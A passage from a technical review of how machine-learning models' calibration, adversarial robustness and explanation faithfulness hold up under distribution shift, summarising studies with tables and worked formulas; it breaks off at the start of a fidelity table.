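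$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big| \;\ge\; \Big|\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,(\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m)\Big| = \big|\mathrm{acc}-\mathrm{conf}\big|,$$

where acc and conf without a subscript are the model's overall accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model's accuracy and average confidence are both 90% on the source data. On the target data, accuracy falls to 75% while average confidence stays at 90%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then at least 15%, however well calibrated the model was on the source data.

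If a model's confidence does not change when the data shift, a 15-point loss of accuracy accounts for a 15-point rise in expected calibration error (ECE). A study that reports both may therefore have measured the same loss twice. Only a further rise in ECE is excess decay.

The two sides of the inequality are equal if the model is overconfident in every bin. If this is true on both source and target data, the rise in ECE equals the drop in accuracy minus the drop in average confidence. ECE can then rise by more points than accuracy falls only if the model's average confidence increases as its accuracy falls.

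### Tests on distorted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large-scale study of calibration under shift. They trained networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, to the test images at five intensities each. They compared an ordinary network with several methods for making its confidence more reliable. These included temperature scaling; dropout, which repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and averages the results; and ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

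The table gives the ECE on the distorted images. For each method, the ECE was below the lower quartile for a quarter of the distortions and above the upper quartile for another quarter.

| Data and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
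| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet, dropout | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling was better than no correction on both collections, and it also beat the ensemble on the easiest CIFAR-10 distortions. But under strong distortion, temperature scaling's ECE rose steeply, while the ensemble's rose much less. Larger single networks did not match the ensemble, so its advantage did not come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of ten.

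Averaging helps because separately trained networks tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three networks see a blurred X-ray, and each is 95% confident in a different one of three diagnoses. Their average gives each diagnosis a probability of about one third, so confidence falls where the networks are unreliable. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) obtained a similar benefit from a single network. They trained it to classify several unrelated images at once, which made separate parts of the network learn the task independently. At test time they gave all the parts the same image and averaged their answers. In a simpler design whose parts shared one image during training, the answers were almost identical, so averaging could add little.

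Ensembles are not always better calibrated than a single network. Ovadia and colleagues also trained models to predict clicks on online advertisements, then replaced some of the data about each advertisement with random values. The median ECE was 9.7% for the ordinary network and 10.0% for the ensemble. Temperature scaling, which was fitted on source data, made the ordinary network's calibration worse, with a median ECE of 11.3%.

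*Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2023) reports both calibration and accuracy for the same models on distorted CIFAR images, so we can compare how much each declines. It also tests a kind of ensemble that needs little compute, made of six thinned-out copies of one trained network.

| Data and model | Accuracy, original → distorted | Points lost | ECE, original → distorted | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
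| CIFAR-10, single network | 96.0% → 76.1% | 19.9 | 2.3% → 15.3% | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10, four networks | 96.6% → 77.9% | 18.7 | 1.0% → 8.7% | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, six thinned copies | 96.5% → 76.2% | 20.3 | 0.5% → 8.1% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, single network | 79.8% → 51.4% | 28.4 | 8.6% → 23.9% | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-100, six thinned copies | 82.7% → 52.7% | 30.0 | 1.3% → 13.1% | 11.8 |

In every row, accuracy fell by more points than ECE rose. If the single CIFAR-10 network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell from about 98% to 91% while its accuracy fell 20 points. Its calibration held up fairly well compared with a network whose confidence does not change at all, but failed badly compared with one that stays calibrated.

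This choice of baseline does not affect the comparison between the single network and the six thinned copies. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the single network was 76.1% accurate and the copies 76.2%, but the copies had little more than half the ECE. The loss of accuracy therefore does not determine the loss of calibration. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) found an even larger difference in ECE with a method that treats some of a network's parameters as uncertain. On the mildest distortions, an ordinary network had an error rate of 16% and an ECE of 12%, while the new method had an error rate of 17% and an ECE of 3%.

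### Do newer models stay calibrated?

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer and colleagues compared several generations of ImageNet classifiers. The best calibrated were vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, newer models that don't use the convolutions (small filters that slide across the picture) of older image networks. As image distortion increased, calibration worsened more slowly in these newer models than in older ones. For the three best families, ECE changed much less than the error rate.

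This is a counterexample to the idea that calibration fails first. By the inequality, a low ECE on distorted images means average confidence was close to accuracy, so these models must have become less confident as they made more mistakes. Minderer and colleagues conclude that for some recent model families, the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice than the loss of calibration.

Within most model families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on strongly distorted ones. A developer who tested only on ordinary images could therefore have wrongly concluded that smaller models would also be better calibrated on strongly distorted images.

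Between families, however, Minderer and colleagues found that the models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on the original ImageNet images were largely also the best on new photographs, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult images. Ovadia and colleagues had found that good calibration on source data did not usually carry over, but they compared ways of correcting the confidence of similar networks, while Minderer and colleagues compared different kinds of network. Calibration on source data may therefore help a developer choose an architecture but be of little use in predicting which correction will keep working when the data change.

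One family of models seemed to become better calibrated as the images got worse. Its developers trained it with label smoothing, which replaces each "100% dog" label with a softer one, such as "95% dog", and spreads the remainder over all the categories. This made the models underconfident. For example, a model with 90% accuracy and 80% average confidence has an ECE of at least 10%. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 80% but leaves its confidence unchanged, the gap between the two disappears. After Minderer and colleagues removed the initial underconfidence with temperature scaling, this family's ECE rose with distortion, as the other families' did.

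Measured ECE also depends on the number of bins. If a bin holds only 25 predictions with a confidence of 80%, its accuracy will typically differ from 80% by several points by chance, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. ECE counts this chance error as miscalibration. The error tends to be larger when accuracy is lower, so a shift can raise the measured ECE without making calibration worse. In one comparison by Minderer and colleagues, the more accurate models had a higher or lower ECE depending on the number of bins. The differences between model families were much the same on measures that need no bins.

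Small differences in calibration may matter less than they seem. Minderer and colleagues calculated the costs for someone who acts on a model's confident answers and pays for a human review of the rest. They compared two vision transformers. The larger had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, while the smaller had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%. The more accurate model was cheaper at every combination of costs and review rates they tried, despite its worse calibration.

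### New hospitals, scanners and styles of image

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that occur when models are in use. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. The test images included chest X-rays from another hospital, mammograms from other scanners, wildlife photographs from new places, and drawings of objects that appeared only as photographs in the training data.

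Some of the models started from random numbers, and others started from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. The models that started from foundation models were substantially better calibrated on target data, whichever correction the researchers applied. A comparison of two networks of the same size indicated that the benefit came from the earlier training.

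This seems to conflict with a result of Minderer and colleagues, who increased the number of images in a network's earlier training from 1.3 million to 300 million and saw almost no change in ECE. But they compared ECE on source data, and even their smallest collection was several times larger than the largest training set that Roschewitz and colleagues list, which has about 272,000 images. Earlier training may help most when the task has fewer images or when the data later change.

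Roschewitz and colleagues also found an easy way to improve temperature scaling. They added about one photograph of a texture for every ten held-out source images, labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every category, and chose T on the combined set. For single models, this kind of addition gave the best calibration on target data in all eight tasks, although the textures were unrelated to X-rays or wildlife.

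The procedure suggests why this works. A model may be confident that a picture of tree bark shows pneumonia, and the new label penalises that confidence. Because the same T applies to all images, reducing the penalty means raising T, which lowers the model's confidence in every prediction. This helps when accuracy is about to fall, but it can make the model underconfident when the data stay the same. On several tasks the addition did raise the ECE on source data, sometimes substantially.

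A more elaborate method, designed for shifted data, already used such unrelated images. When Roschewitz and colleagues used the same images with ordinary temperature scaling, it did at least as well, so most of the elaborate method's advantage had apparently come from the images.

Ensembles were an exception, because adding texture images when fitting the correction often worsened their calibration on both source and target data. Averaging three models improved calibration on both, but it already lowers confidence when the models disagree, so lowering it further may go too far. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging gave better calibration on target data, while applying it after averaging was often better on source data. The best results overall came from ensembles of models that had started from foundation models and were corrected individually.

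Developers can also discourage high confidence during training. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with a penalty for very confident predictions. Without later correction, this halved the ECE on target data in two of the tasks, compared with ordinary training, but it often worsened calibration on source data. After a correction such as temperature scaling, no training method was consistently best.

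### Can developers correct confidence without target labels?

Calibration on the source data worsens because developers choose a single T before they know how severe the shift will be. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) tried to choose T after the new images arrive, without using their labels. They made five copies of the held-out source images, each more coarsely pixelated than the last, and fitted a separate T for the original set and for each copy. They then used the T from the set on which the model's average confidence was closest to its average confidence on the new images.

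On black-and-white sketches of ImageNet objects, the ordinary network had an ECE of 22.3%. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced this to 16.1% and the new method to 10.7%. On new photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet, the three figures were 8.8%, 4.8% and 4.4%. Choosing T afresh made a large difference only on the sketches, which were the larger shift. Salvador and colleagues also fitted one T to all six sets together. This improved calibration under strong distortion but worsened it under mild distortion, much as the texture images had.

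The method can detect a change in the images only if the change makes the model less confident. Salvador and colleagues tested the method on pictures of everyday objects in four styles, using models that had also seen unlabelled images in the new style. When the style changed from art to clip art, the ECE was 28.1% with both the new method and ordinary temperature scaling. The method had probably chosen the undistorted set, because the model's average confidence on clip art was still high. Over twelve such changes of style, the average ECE was 14.3% with the method and 14.0% with no correction.

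Other methods give more weight to the source images that most resemble the target images. On the ImageNet sketches, two of these methods produced ECEs of 38.8% and 52.2%, far worse than with no correction. The weights are hard to estimate when the two sets of images have little in common.

No method can work for every shift, and a deeper reason is that calibrating a classifier on shifted data is equivalent to predicting its accuracy there. Moreo (2025) proves this in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, showing that a perfect solution to either problem could be used to solve the other. One direction follows from the inequality, since a model with an ECE of zero has an average confidence equal to its accuracy.

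Unlabelled images are not always enough to estimate a model's accuracy. In the earlier example of the new COVID-19 code, the labels of some X-rays changed but the images did not, so a model trained on the old labels would be as confident as before but wrong more often. Any correction made without labels from the new data must therefore assume something about how the data have changed.

### Unfamiliar topics and language models

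Sometimes the right answer is not among those a model can give. Ovadia and colleagues trained a text classifier to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then gave it posts on ten other topics. Every answer on the new posts was wrong, so its confidence should have been very low. Temperature scaling hardly increased its uncertainty on these posts, and only ensembles were consistently more uncertain than on familiar topics. In a similar test, they gave models DNA sequences from ten familiar and sixty unfamiliar classes of bacteria. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

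These were small networks that chose from fixed lists of answers, so the results are weak evidence about today's large language models. A language model can express confidence through the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, or through a percentage it writes when asked how sure it is. These two measures can disagree, and one could stay calibrated when the data change while the other does not.

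The inequality applies to both, so a high ECE on unfamiliar questions does not by itself show that calibration worsens faster than accuracy. Testing that would require accuracy, average confidence and ECE for the same model on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

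## Does resistance to adversarial attack carry over to new data?

Resistance to adversarial attack carries over only partly to new data. When images change, attack-resistant classifiers usually lose a larger share of their accuracy under attack than of their ordinary accuracy. Some of this extra loss may occur because the new images are harder to classify. Still, a model's accuracy under attack on source data is a good guide to its accuracy under attack on most kinds of new images.

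### How adversarial training works

Attacks on image classifiers work because many tiny changes add up. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If a slight change to each number lowers the model's raw score for the right answer by 0.001, changing all of them lowers it by about 3, which is often enough for another answer to score highest.

Adversarial training prepares a model for such changes by training it on the most damaging alterations of the source images. To find an alteration, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. If the altered image differs from the original by more than the permitted amount, the program reduces the difference to that amount. It repeats these steps several times before each update to the model.

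The limit can apply to each pixel separately, as in the rule of 8 steps out of 255, or to the total change, measured as the straight-line distance between the two images. Under a total limit, the more an attacker changes one part of the image, the less they can change the rest.

*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) compares models with and without this training on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ordinary models had a source accuracy of 94.7%, but only 1.6% of their answers were right under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 2 steps. Training on a mixture of original and altered images raised accuracy under attack to 76.0% and lowered source accuracy to 92.8%. TRADES, a variant that penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the original and the altered image, had an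 accuracy under attack of 79.9% and a source accuracy of 91.2%.

### Hundreds of models under 23 shifts

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained, on 23 changes to the data. Eight changes used other image collections, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, such as new photographs or artistic renditions of the same categories. The other 15 applied artificial distortions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five intensities. Attacks were subject to the same limits as during training, so only the images were new.

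On new data, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models when attacks were limited in how much they could change each pixel, 20 points when attacks were limited in how much they could change the whole image, and 27 points for ImageNet models. With the per-pixel limit, the CIFAR-10 models lost an average of 30 points in fog, 32 with altered contrast and 38 on artistic renditions.

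These losses include images that the model got wrong before any attack. To separate these from the successful attacks, one can write

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{surviving share},$$

where the surviving share is the proportion of correct answers that withstand the attack. The table applies this split to three of the models. For each one, the target score gives equal weight to the average over the alternative collections and the average over the distortions.

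| Model | Accuracy, source → target | Robust accuracy, source → target | Surviving share, source → target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust on source data | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 76% → 58% |
| CIFAR-10, weakest of the 20 listed | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | 52% → 39% |
| ImageNet, most robust on source data | 78.9% → 45.8% | 59.8% → 23.6% | 76% → 51% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model lost 17.2 points of accuracy and 26.3 points of robust accuracy on the new images. If the share of its correct predictions that survive attack had stayed at 76%, its robust accuracy would have fallen from 70.7% to 57.7%. By this baseline, the loss of accuracy accounts for 13.0 of the 26.3 points, and the other 13.3 are excess decay. A stricter baseline attributes to the loss of accuracy only the decay that it makes mathematically unavoidable. By that baseline, the entire 26.3-point loss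 is excess, because a model with 76.0% accuracy could still have 70.7% robust accuracy.

The weakest listed model lost 18.4 points of accuracy and 18.0 points of robust accuracy, but it retained 78% of its accuracy and only 58% of its robust accuracy. Attacks therefore overturned a larger share of its correct answers on the new data, which a comparison of points alone would miss.

The surviving shares in the table are ratios of averages, so they give more weight to the shifts on which the model was more accurate. They can also hide individual shifts on which the share stayed high or fell sharply.

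### Could harder images explain the extra loss?

The surviving share can fall without any special failure of adversarial training. Suppose every image has a safety margin, the size of the smallest alteration that would make a correct answer wrong. The margin is negative if the answer is already wrong. Accuracy is the share of images with a margin above zero, and robust accuracy is the share with a margin above the attacker's limit.

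Now suppose the margins follow a bell curve and a shift lowers all of them by the same amount. Some correct answers become wrong, and many that were safe become vulnerable, so both accuracy and the surviving share fall. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the robust accuracy to expect on target data is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}-\text{loss}) - \big[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}) - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{rob}_{\text{source}})\big]\Big),$$

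where acc is accuracy, rob is robust accuracy and the loss is the number of points by which accuracy fell. The term in square brackets is the attacker's limit, measured in widths of the bell curve, and the shift does not change it.

This calculation gives about 41% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, against a measured 44.4%. It gives 23% for the weakest listed model, against 25.3%, and 25% for the ImageNet model, against 23.6%. The calculation is rough because real margins may not follow a bell curve and the scores are averages over many shifts. Still, it accounts for the size of the losses fairly well without assuming a separate failure of attack resistance, though the losses are just as serious for users who rely on that resistance.

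A change in the images can also let an attacker do more within the same fixed limit. If fog halves all the differences in brightness within a picture, an alteration of 8 steps becomes twice as large relative to those differences. This may contribute to the large losses in fog.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, found that such effects persist even when developers retrain the model on the changed images. They pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images towards the extremes, which left the objects recognisable, and then trained and tested new models on these images. As they pushed the values further, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while the same models' ordinary accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Changes in brightness also greatly affected robust accuracy but hardly affected the accuracy of ordinary models.

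They explain the difference mathematically. If a transformation of the images can be undone, the best possible classifier is as accurate afterwards as before, because it could first undo the transformation. But the best possible robust accuracy can fall, because the transformation can move images of different categories closer together while the limit on how much an attacker can change each image stays the same. A developer who repeats the training on a new hospital's X-rays therefore cannot count on the same resistance to attack, even if accuracy is unchanged.

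### Source robustness as a guide to target robustness

Li, Wang and colleagues also measured how well robust accuracy on the source data predicts robust accuracy on the target data. For most of the changes to the data, a linear fit had an R² above 0.9. They report that this relation was even stronger than the corresponding one for accuracy. By this measure, resistance to attack does not fail before accuracy, unlike fairness in the chest X-ray models that Yang and colleagues tested.

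A model's score on source data is a guide only to the same kind of score on target data. On CIFAR-10, source accuracy had no clear relation to target robust accuracy, because models trade accuracy against robustness to different degrees. A developer who wants a model to resist attacks on new data therefore has to measure its robust accuracy on source data rather than infer it from ordinary accuracy.

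The lines were also less steep for robust accuracy than for accuracy, so gains on source data led to smaller gains on target data. The most robust CIFAR-10 model beat the least robust one listed by 27.4 points on source data but by 19.1 on target data. For ImageNet models tested on foggy images, ten more points of robust accuracy on source data gave only about one more point on target data.

Li, Wang and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on source data. On the changed data, its predicted robust accuracy was 66% for CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel limit, 71% with a total limit, and 43% for ImageNet. This extrapolation goes far beyond any existing model, so the figures reflect the trend for current methods rather than a firm upper limit.

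The relation was weaker for noise, fog, altered contrast and artistic renditions of the CIFAR-10 categories. It weakened further when the researchers removed the poorer models, most of which they had trained themselves with similar recipes. The exceptions to the relation were mainly strong models from other groups, which had used more varied methods. The high R² may therefore be partly due to the similarity of the models, so a developer with an unusual training method should rely on the relation less.

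One such model lost 46 points of robust accuracy under one type of random noise, compared with an average of 9. This weakness was hard to detect from accuracy. Averaged over all the changes to the data, the model's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 69.4%, much like that of a second model with similar scores on the source data, which fell from 88.2% to 69.8%. But its robust accuracy fell from 60.9% to 35.1%, while the second model's fell from 60.1% to 38.2%. Three other models trained with the same method as the first did not have this weakness, so the method alone cannot have caused it.

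Methods that protect accuracy against shift do not necessarily protect robust accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a model designed for distorted images. Its accuracy on the new data was 83.5%, higher than that of the most robust CIFAR-10 model, but it had almost no resistance to attack, with a robust accuracy of 1.0% on the source data and 0.5% on the new data. Extra training images and newer architectures improved robust accuracy on the new data, but mostly by about as much as expected from the fitted lines, given the higher source scores.

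### Attacks that were absent from training

A model can lose its resistance when the attacker's methods change, even if the original images, and therefore the model's accuracy on them, stay the same. Li, Wang and colleagues kept the source images and tested models against six attacks not used in training. Two were similar to the training attack but had a larger limit on the change to the image or measured that change differently. The others recoloured the image, bent it slightly, or made changes limited by a measure of visual similarity.

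Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models with a per-pixel limit on attacks, 42 points for those with a total limit and 22 points for ImageNet models. Accuracy did not change, so the whole loss came from a fall in the share of correct predictions that survived attack. But some loss was inevitable because some of the attacks were stronger. An attacker who may alter every pixel by up to 12 steps can also make any change allowed to an attacker limited to 8.

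Source robustness predicted resistance to the two closely related attacks well, with an R² above 0.7. But for CIFAR-10 models with a per-pixel limit, R² was close to zero for the bending attack and one of the attacks based on visual similarity. Model rankings could also change greatly. One model ranked 70th against the familiar attack but third when the researchers averaged its results on new data and new attacks. Its robust accuracy against the six attacks was 46.2%, compared with 35.8% for the model that ranked first on source data.

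### Does training on several kinds of image help?

Alhamoud and colleagues concluded, more hopefully than Li, Wang and colleagues, that robustness generalises to unseen kinds of data. They trained each model on several kinds of image and tested it on another kind, for example training on photographs, paintings and cartoons and testing on sketches. In a medical test, they trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and tested them on images from a fifth.

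The table gives their results for training on a mixture of original and altered images. The last column gives the robust accuracy expected from the bell-curve calculation if the shift had lowered every safety margin equally.

| Images | Accuracy, source → target | Robust accuracy, source → target | Surviving share, source → target | Expected robust accuracy, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% | 47% |
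| Everyday objects in four styles | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% | 32% |
| Photographs from four collections | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% | 46% |
| Wildlife in new locations | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% | 14% |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% | 74% |

In the first three rows, the surviving share fell by only 6 to 8 points, much less than in the benchmark by Li, Wang and colleagues, and robust accuracy was slightly or clearly above the expected value. In the other two rows, robust accuracy was at least 10 points below the expected value. The wildlife models were poor at the task itself in new locations, but the hospital models lost only 3.9 points of accuracy while losing 22.3 points of robust accuracy. Models trained with TRADES showed the same pattern, losing 3.1 and 18.3 points. The hospital test is therefore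 the clearest case here of models losing resistance to attack while still succeeding at the task, and a uniform fall in safety margins does not explain it.

Alhamoud and colleagues call the 61.0% robust accuracy at the new hospital promising because ordinary training gave only 0.1% there. Li, Wang and colleagues instead compare each model's target score with its own source score, and by that comparison both studies found a loss. Both groups also agree that models with higher source robustness tend to have higher target robustness.

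Several differences in design could explain why the surviving share held up better in three of the five tests. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on several kinds of image, while each model in the benchmark was trained on a single collection. Their networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, and their attacker could change each pixel by only 2 steps, compared with 4 for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-10 in the benchmark. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so the better results cannot be attributed to the variety of training images alone.

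Alhamoud and colleagues also tested a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and gives the most common answer. If noise of strength σ leads to the top answer with probability p<sub>A</sub> and to the runner-up with probability p<sub>B</sub>, no alteration with a total size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

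can change the answer. With σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 90% and p<sub>B</sub> = 10%, for example, R is 0.64.

The guarantee holds for any image, but on unfamiliar images the votes may be closer and R smaller. On a style of picture absent from training, the average R fell by only about 6%. The share of images with a correct and guaranteed answer fell about four times as much for tissue images from the new hospital as for pictures in a new style. A standard measure of visual similarity did not predict these losses. Photographs were the least similar to the other three styles, yet the guarantees carried over to them best.

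### Adversarial training and reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can also make accuracy fall further when data change. In the first row of the table above, the attack-resistant models were 1.9 points less accurate than ordinary models on source data, but 5.0 points less accurate on the unseen style. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) propose that this happens because adversarial training makes models rely more on incidental cues. These are features that accompany the right answer in the source data without determining it, such as the water behind a duck.

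They prove this for a simple model that predicts a number y by multiplying each feature in x by a weight in θ and adding up the results. If the attacker's change δ has a size of at most ε, the largest squared error the attacker can cause is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(y - \theta\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y-\theta\cdot x| + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

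Here p is 2 for a limit on the total change and infinity for a separate limit on the change in each feature. Adversarial training therefore acts as a penalty on the size of the weights, and the type of limit determines how that size is measured.

Suppose a bird's shape and its background always agree in the source data. The model then makes the same predictions whether it uses only the shape, with a weight of 1, or gives shape and background a weight of ½ each. Under a total limit, q is 2, so the size of the weights is √(¼ + ¼) = 0.71 with both features and 1 with shape alone. Using the background reduces the damage an attacker can do, because the attacker must divide a limited total change between two features. But it also causes errors when birds appear against other backgrounds.

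With a separate limit on each feature, q is 1 and the penalty is the sum of the weights. That sum is 1 in both cases, so using the background doesn't reduce the penalty. Relying on an incidental cue reduces the penalty only if the cue has larger values than the other features. For example, if the background's values were three times as large, a weight of ⅓ would have the same effect as a weight of 1.

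Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on 20 adversarially trained image classifiers. Ten were trained against attacks with a limit on the total change to an image, and ten against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel. Each group included two network sizes, trained at five attack strengths. In one test, the researchers placed objects on backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same category or chosen at random. The loss of accuracy from random backgrounds was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks with a total limit, but in only five of the ten with a per-pixel limit. One network with a total limit had a relative loss of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

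A second test used images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training images. All ten networks trained against attacks with a limit on total change, and six of the ten trained against attacks with a per-pixel limit, lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than ordinary networks did. The difference between the two kinds of limit fits the theory.

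Adversarially trained networks kept about the same proportion of their accuracy as ordinary networks on images with noise or blur, which damage both the object and its background. They kept a smaller proportion than ordinary networks on photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

Moayeri and colleagues then added a faint red or green tint to CIFAR-10 images as a clue to the category. Ordinary networks trained on images with a stronger clue were more accurate under attack, provided the test images had the same tints. Robust accuracy measured on source data may therefore depend partly on incidental cues, and would fall if new data lacked them. The experiment did not test whether it would fall, because the tints stayed the same.

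### What happens to attack resistance after fine-tuning?

Many developers now fine-tune a foundation model, meaning they train it further on their own images. Because both the model and the data change, the results are not directly comparable with tests of a fixed model.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy and attack resistance during fine-tuning. They started from a vision transformer trained on 14 million images and produced 231 fine-tuned models, using seven methods that differ in which of the network's parameters they change. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

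On a dataset of 256 object categories, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for four of the methods. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% after some 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, so by the end only about one in nine correct answers stayed correct under attack. A developer who stopped training when accuracy levelled off would have missed the peak in robust accuracy.

The original network had not undergone adversarial training, so the resistance it lost was weak and accidental. These results don't show how well resistance survives fine-tuning when developers have deliberately trained it into a network.

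The decline was gentle for CIFAR-10, whose ten categories the network had already learned, and steep for tasks such as telling apart 200 species of bird. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that finer distinctions force the model to use details that an attacker can easily alter. Fine-tuning all of the network's parameters, or only those in its last layer, gave a worse balance between accuracy and resistance than most methods that change a small selection of parameters throughout the network.

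They also fine-tuned models on one style of image and tested them, without any attack, on others. Accuracy on the new styles rose and then levelled off along with accuracy on the familiar style, with no decline comparable to that in resistance to attack. Fine-tuning can therefore make models better at handling new kinds of image while making them worse at withstanding attacks.

Adversarial training could preserve resistance during fine-tuning, but repeating it on a large network for every new task takes a lot of computation. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proposes training a separate, smaller network that processes each image before the large one receives it. In its experiments, this improved accuracy under attack on the new tasks without changing the large network. Defences of this type need careful testing, because some earlier ones withstood standard attacks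 but failed against attackers who took the extra processing into account.

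## Do explanations of a model remain faithful outside its training data?

Explanations do not reliably become less faithful when the data change, although some fail badly. The result depends on the kind of explanation and how researchers measure faithfulness. Most studies do not measure the model's performance on the same shift. Two that do, one on house prices and one on reviews of films, restaurants and products, found no consistent sign that faithfulness fails before accuracy.

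### Three kinds of explanation

One way to explain a complex model is to build a simple model that imitates it. The simple model's fidelity, or rate of agreement with the complex model, can be high on source data by coincidence. Suppose that at one hospital every X-ray of a patient with pneumonia shows inflamed lungs and has a marker in the corner, and no other X-ray has either feature. A network that uses only the marker and an imitation that uses only the lungs always agree, so fidelity is 100%. If a second hospital puts the marker on half of its X-rays at random, both fidelity and the network's accuracy fall to 50%, so in this example the explanation and the model fail together. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, use an abstract version of this example to show why high fidelity on source data is not enough.

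Another kind of explanation ranks the words of a text by their influence on the model's answer. Testers score the ranking by sufficiency (keeping only the top words) and comprehensiveness (deleting them). Some researchers rescale both so that higher is better and most scores lie between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1-\frac{p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{kept}}}{p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{empty}}}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{deleted}}}{p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{empty}}},$$

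where any negative drop in probability counts as zero. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a restaurant review is positive, and 50% sure when it receives an empty text. With only the word "delicious" it is 80% sure, and with everything except that word it is 70% sure. The sufficiency of "delicious" is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75 and its comprehensiveness is 20/40 = 0.5.

Finally, researchers can use a dictionary of features to explain what happens inside a model. At each layer, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder determines which features to use and how strongly, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as a nationality. A transcoder is similar,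 but it predicts the output of part of a layer from its input. Researchers measure how well the features reconstruct the activations, or how much the model's score for its answer drops when they delete the most important features.

### How much fidelity do imitation models lose?

Lakkaraju and colleagues used data from one place to explain a five-layer neural network, then measured how faithful the explanations were on data from another. The tasks were to predict whether defendants on bail would commit new crimes, whether pupils would finish high school on time, and whether patients had diabetes. Each dataset covered between 19,000 and 31,000 people from two states, school districts or counties.

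The researchers compared their own method with three standard ones, LIME, SHAP and MUSE. LIME and SHAP fit simple linear models around individual predictions, while MUSE produces rules for the network as a whole. The table gives the fidelity of each method on source and target data.

| Method | Bail | School | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
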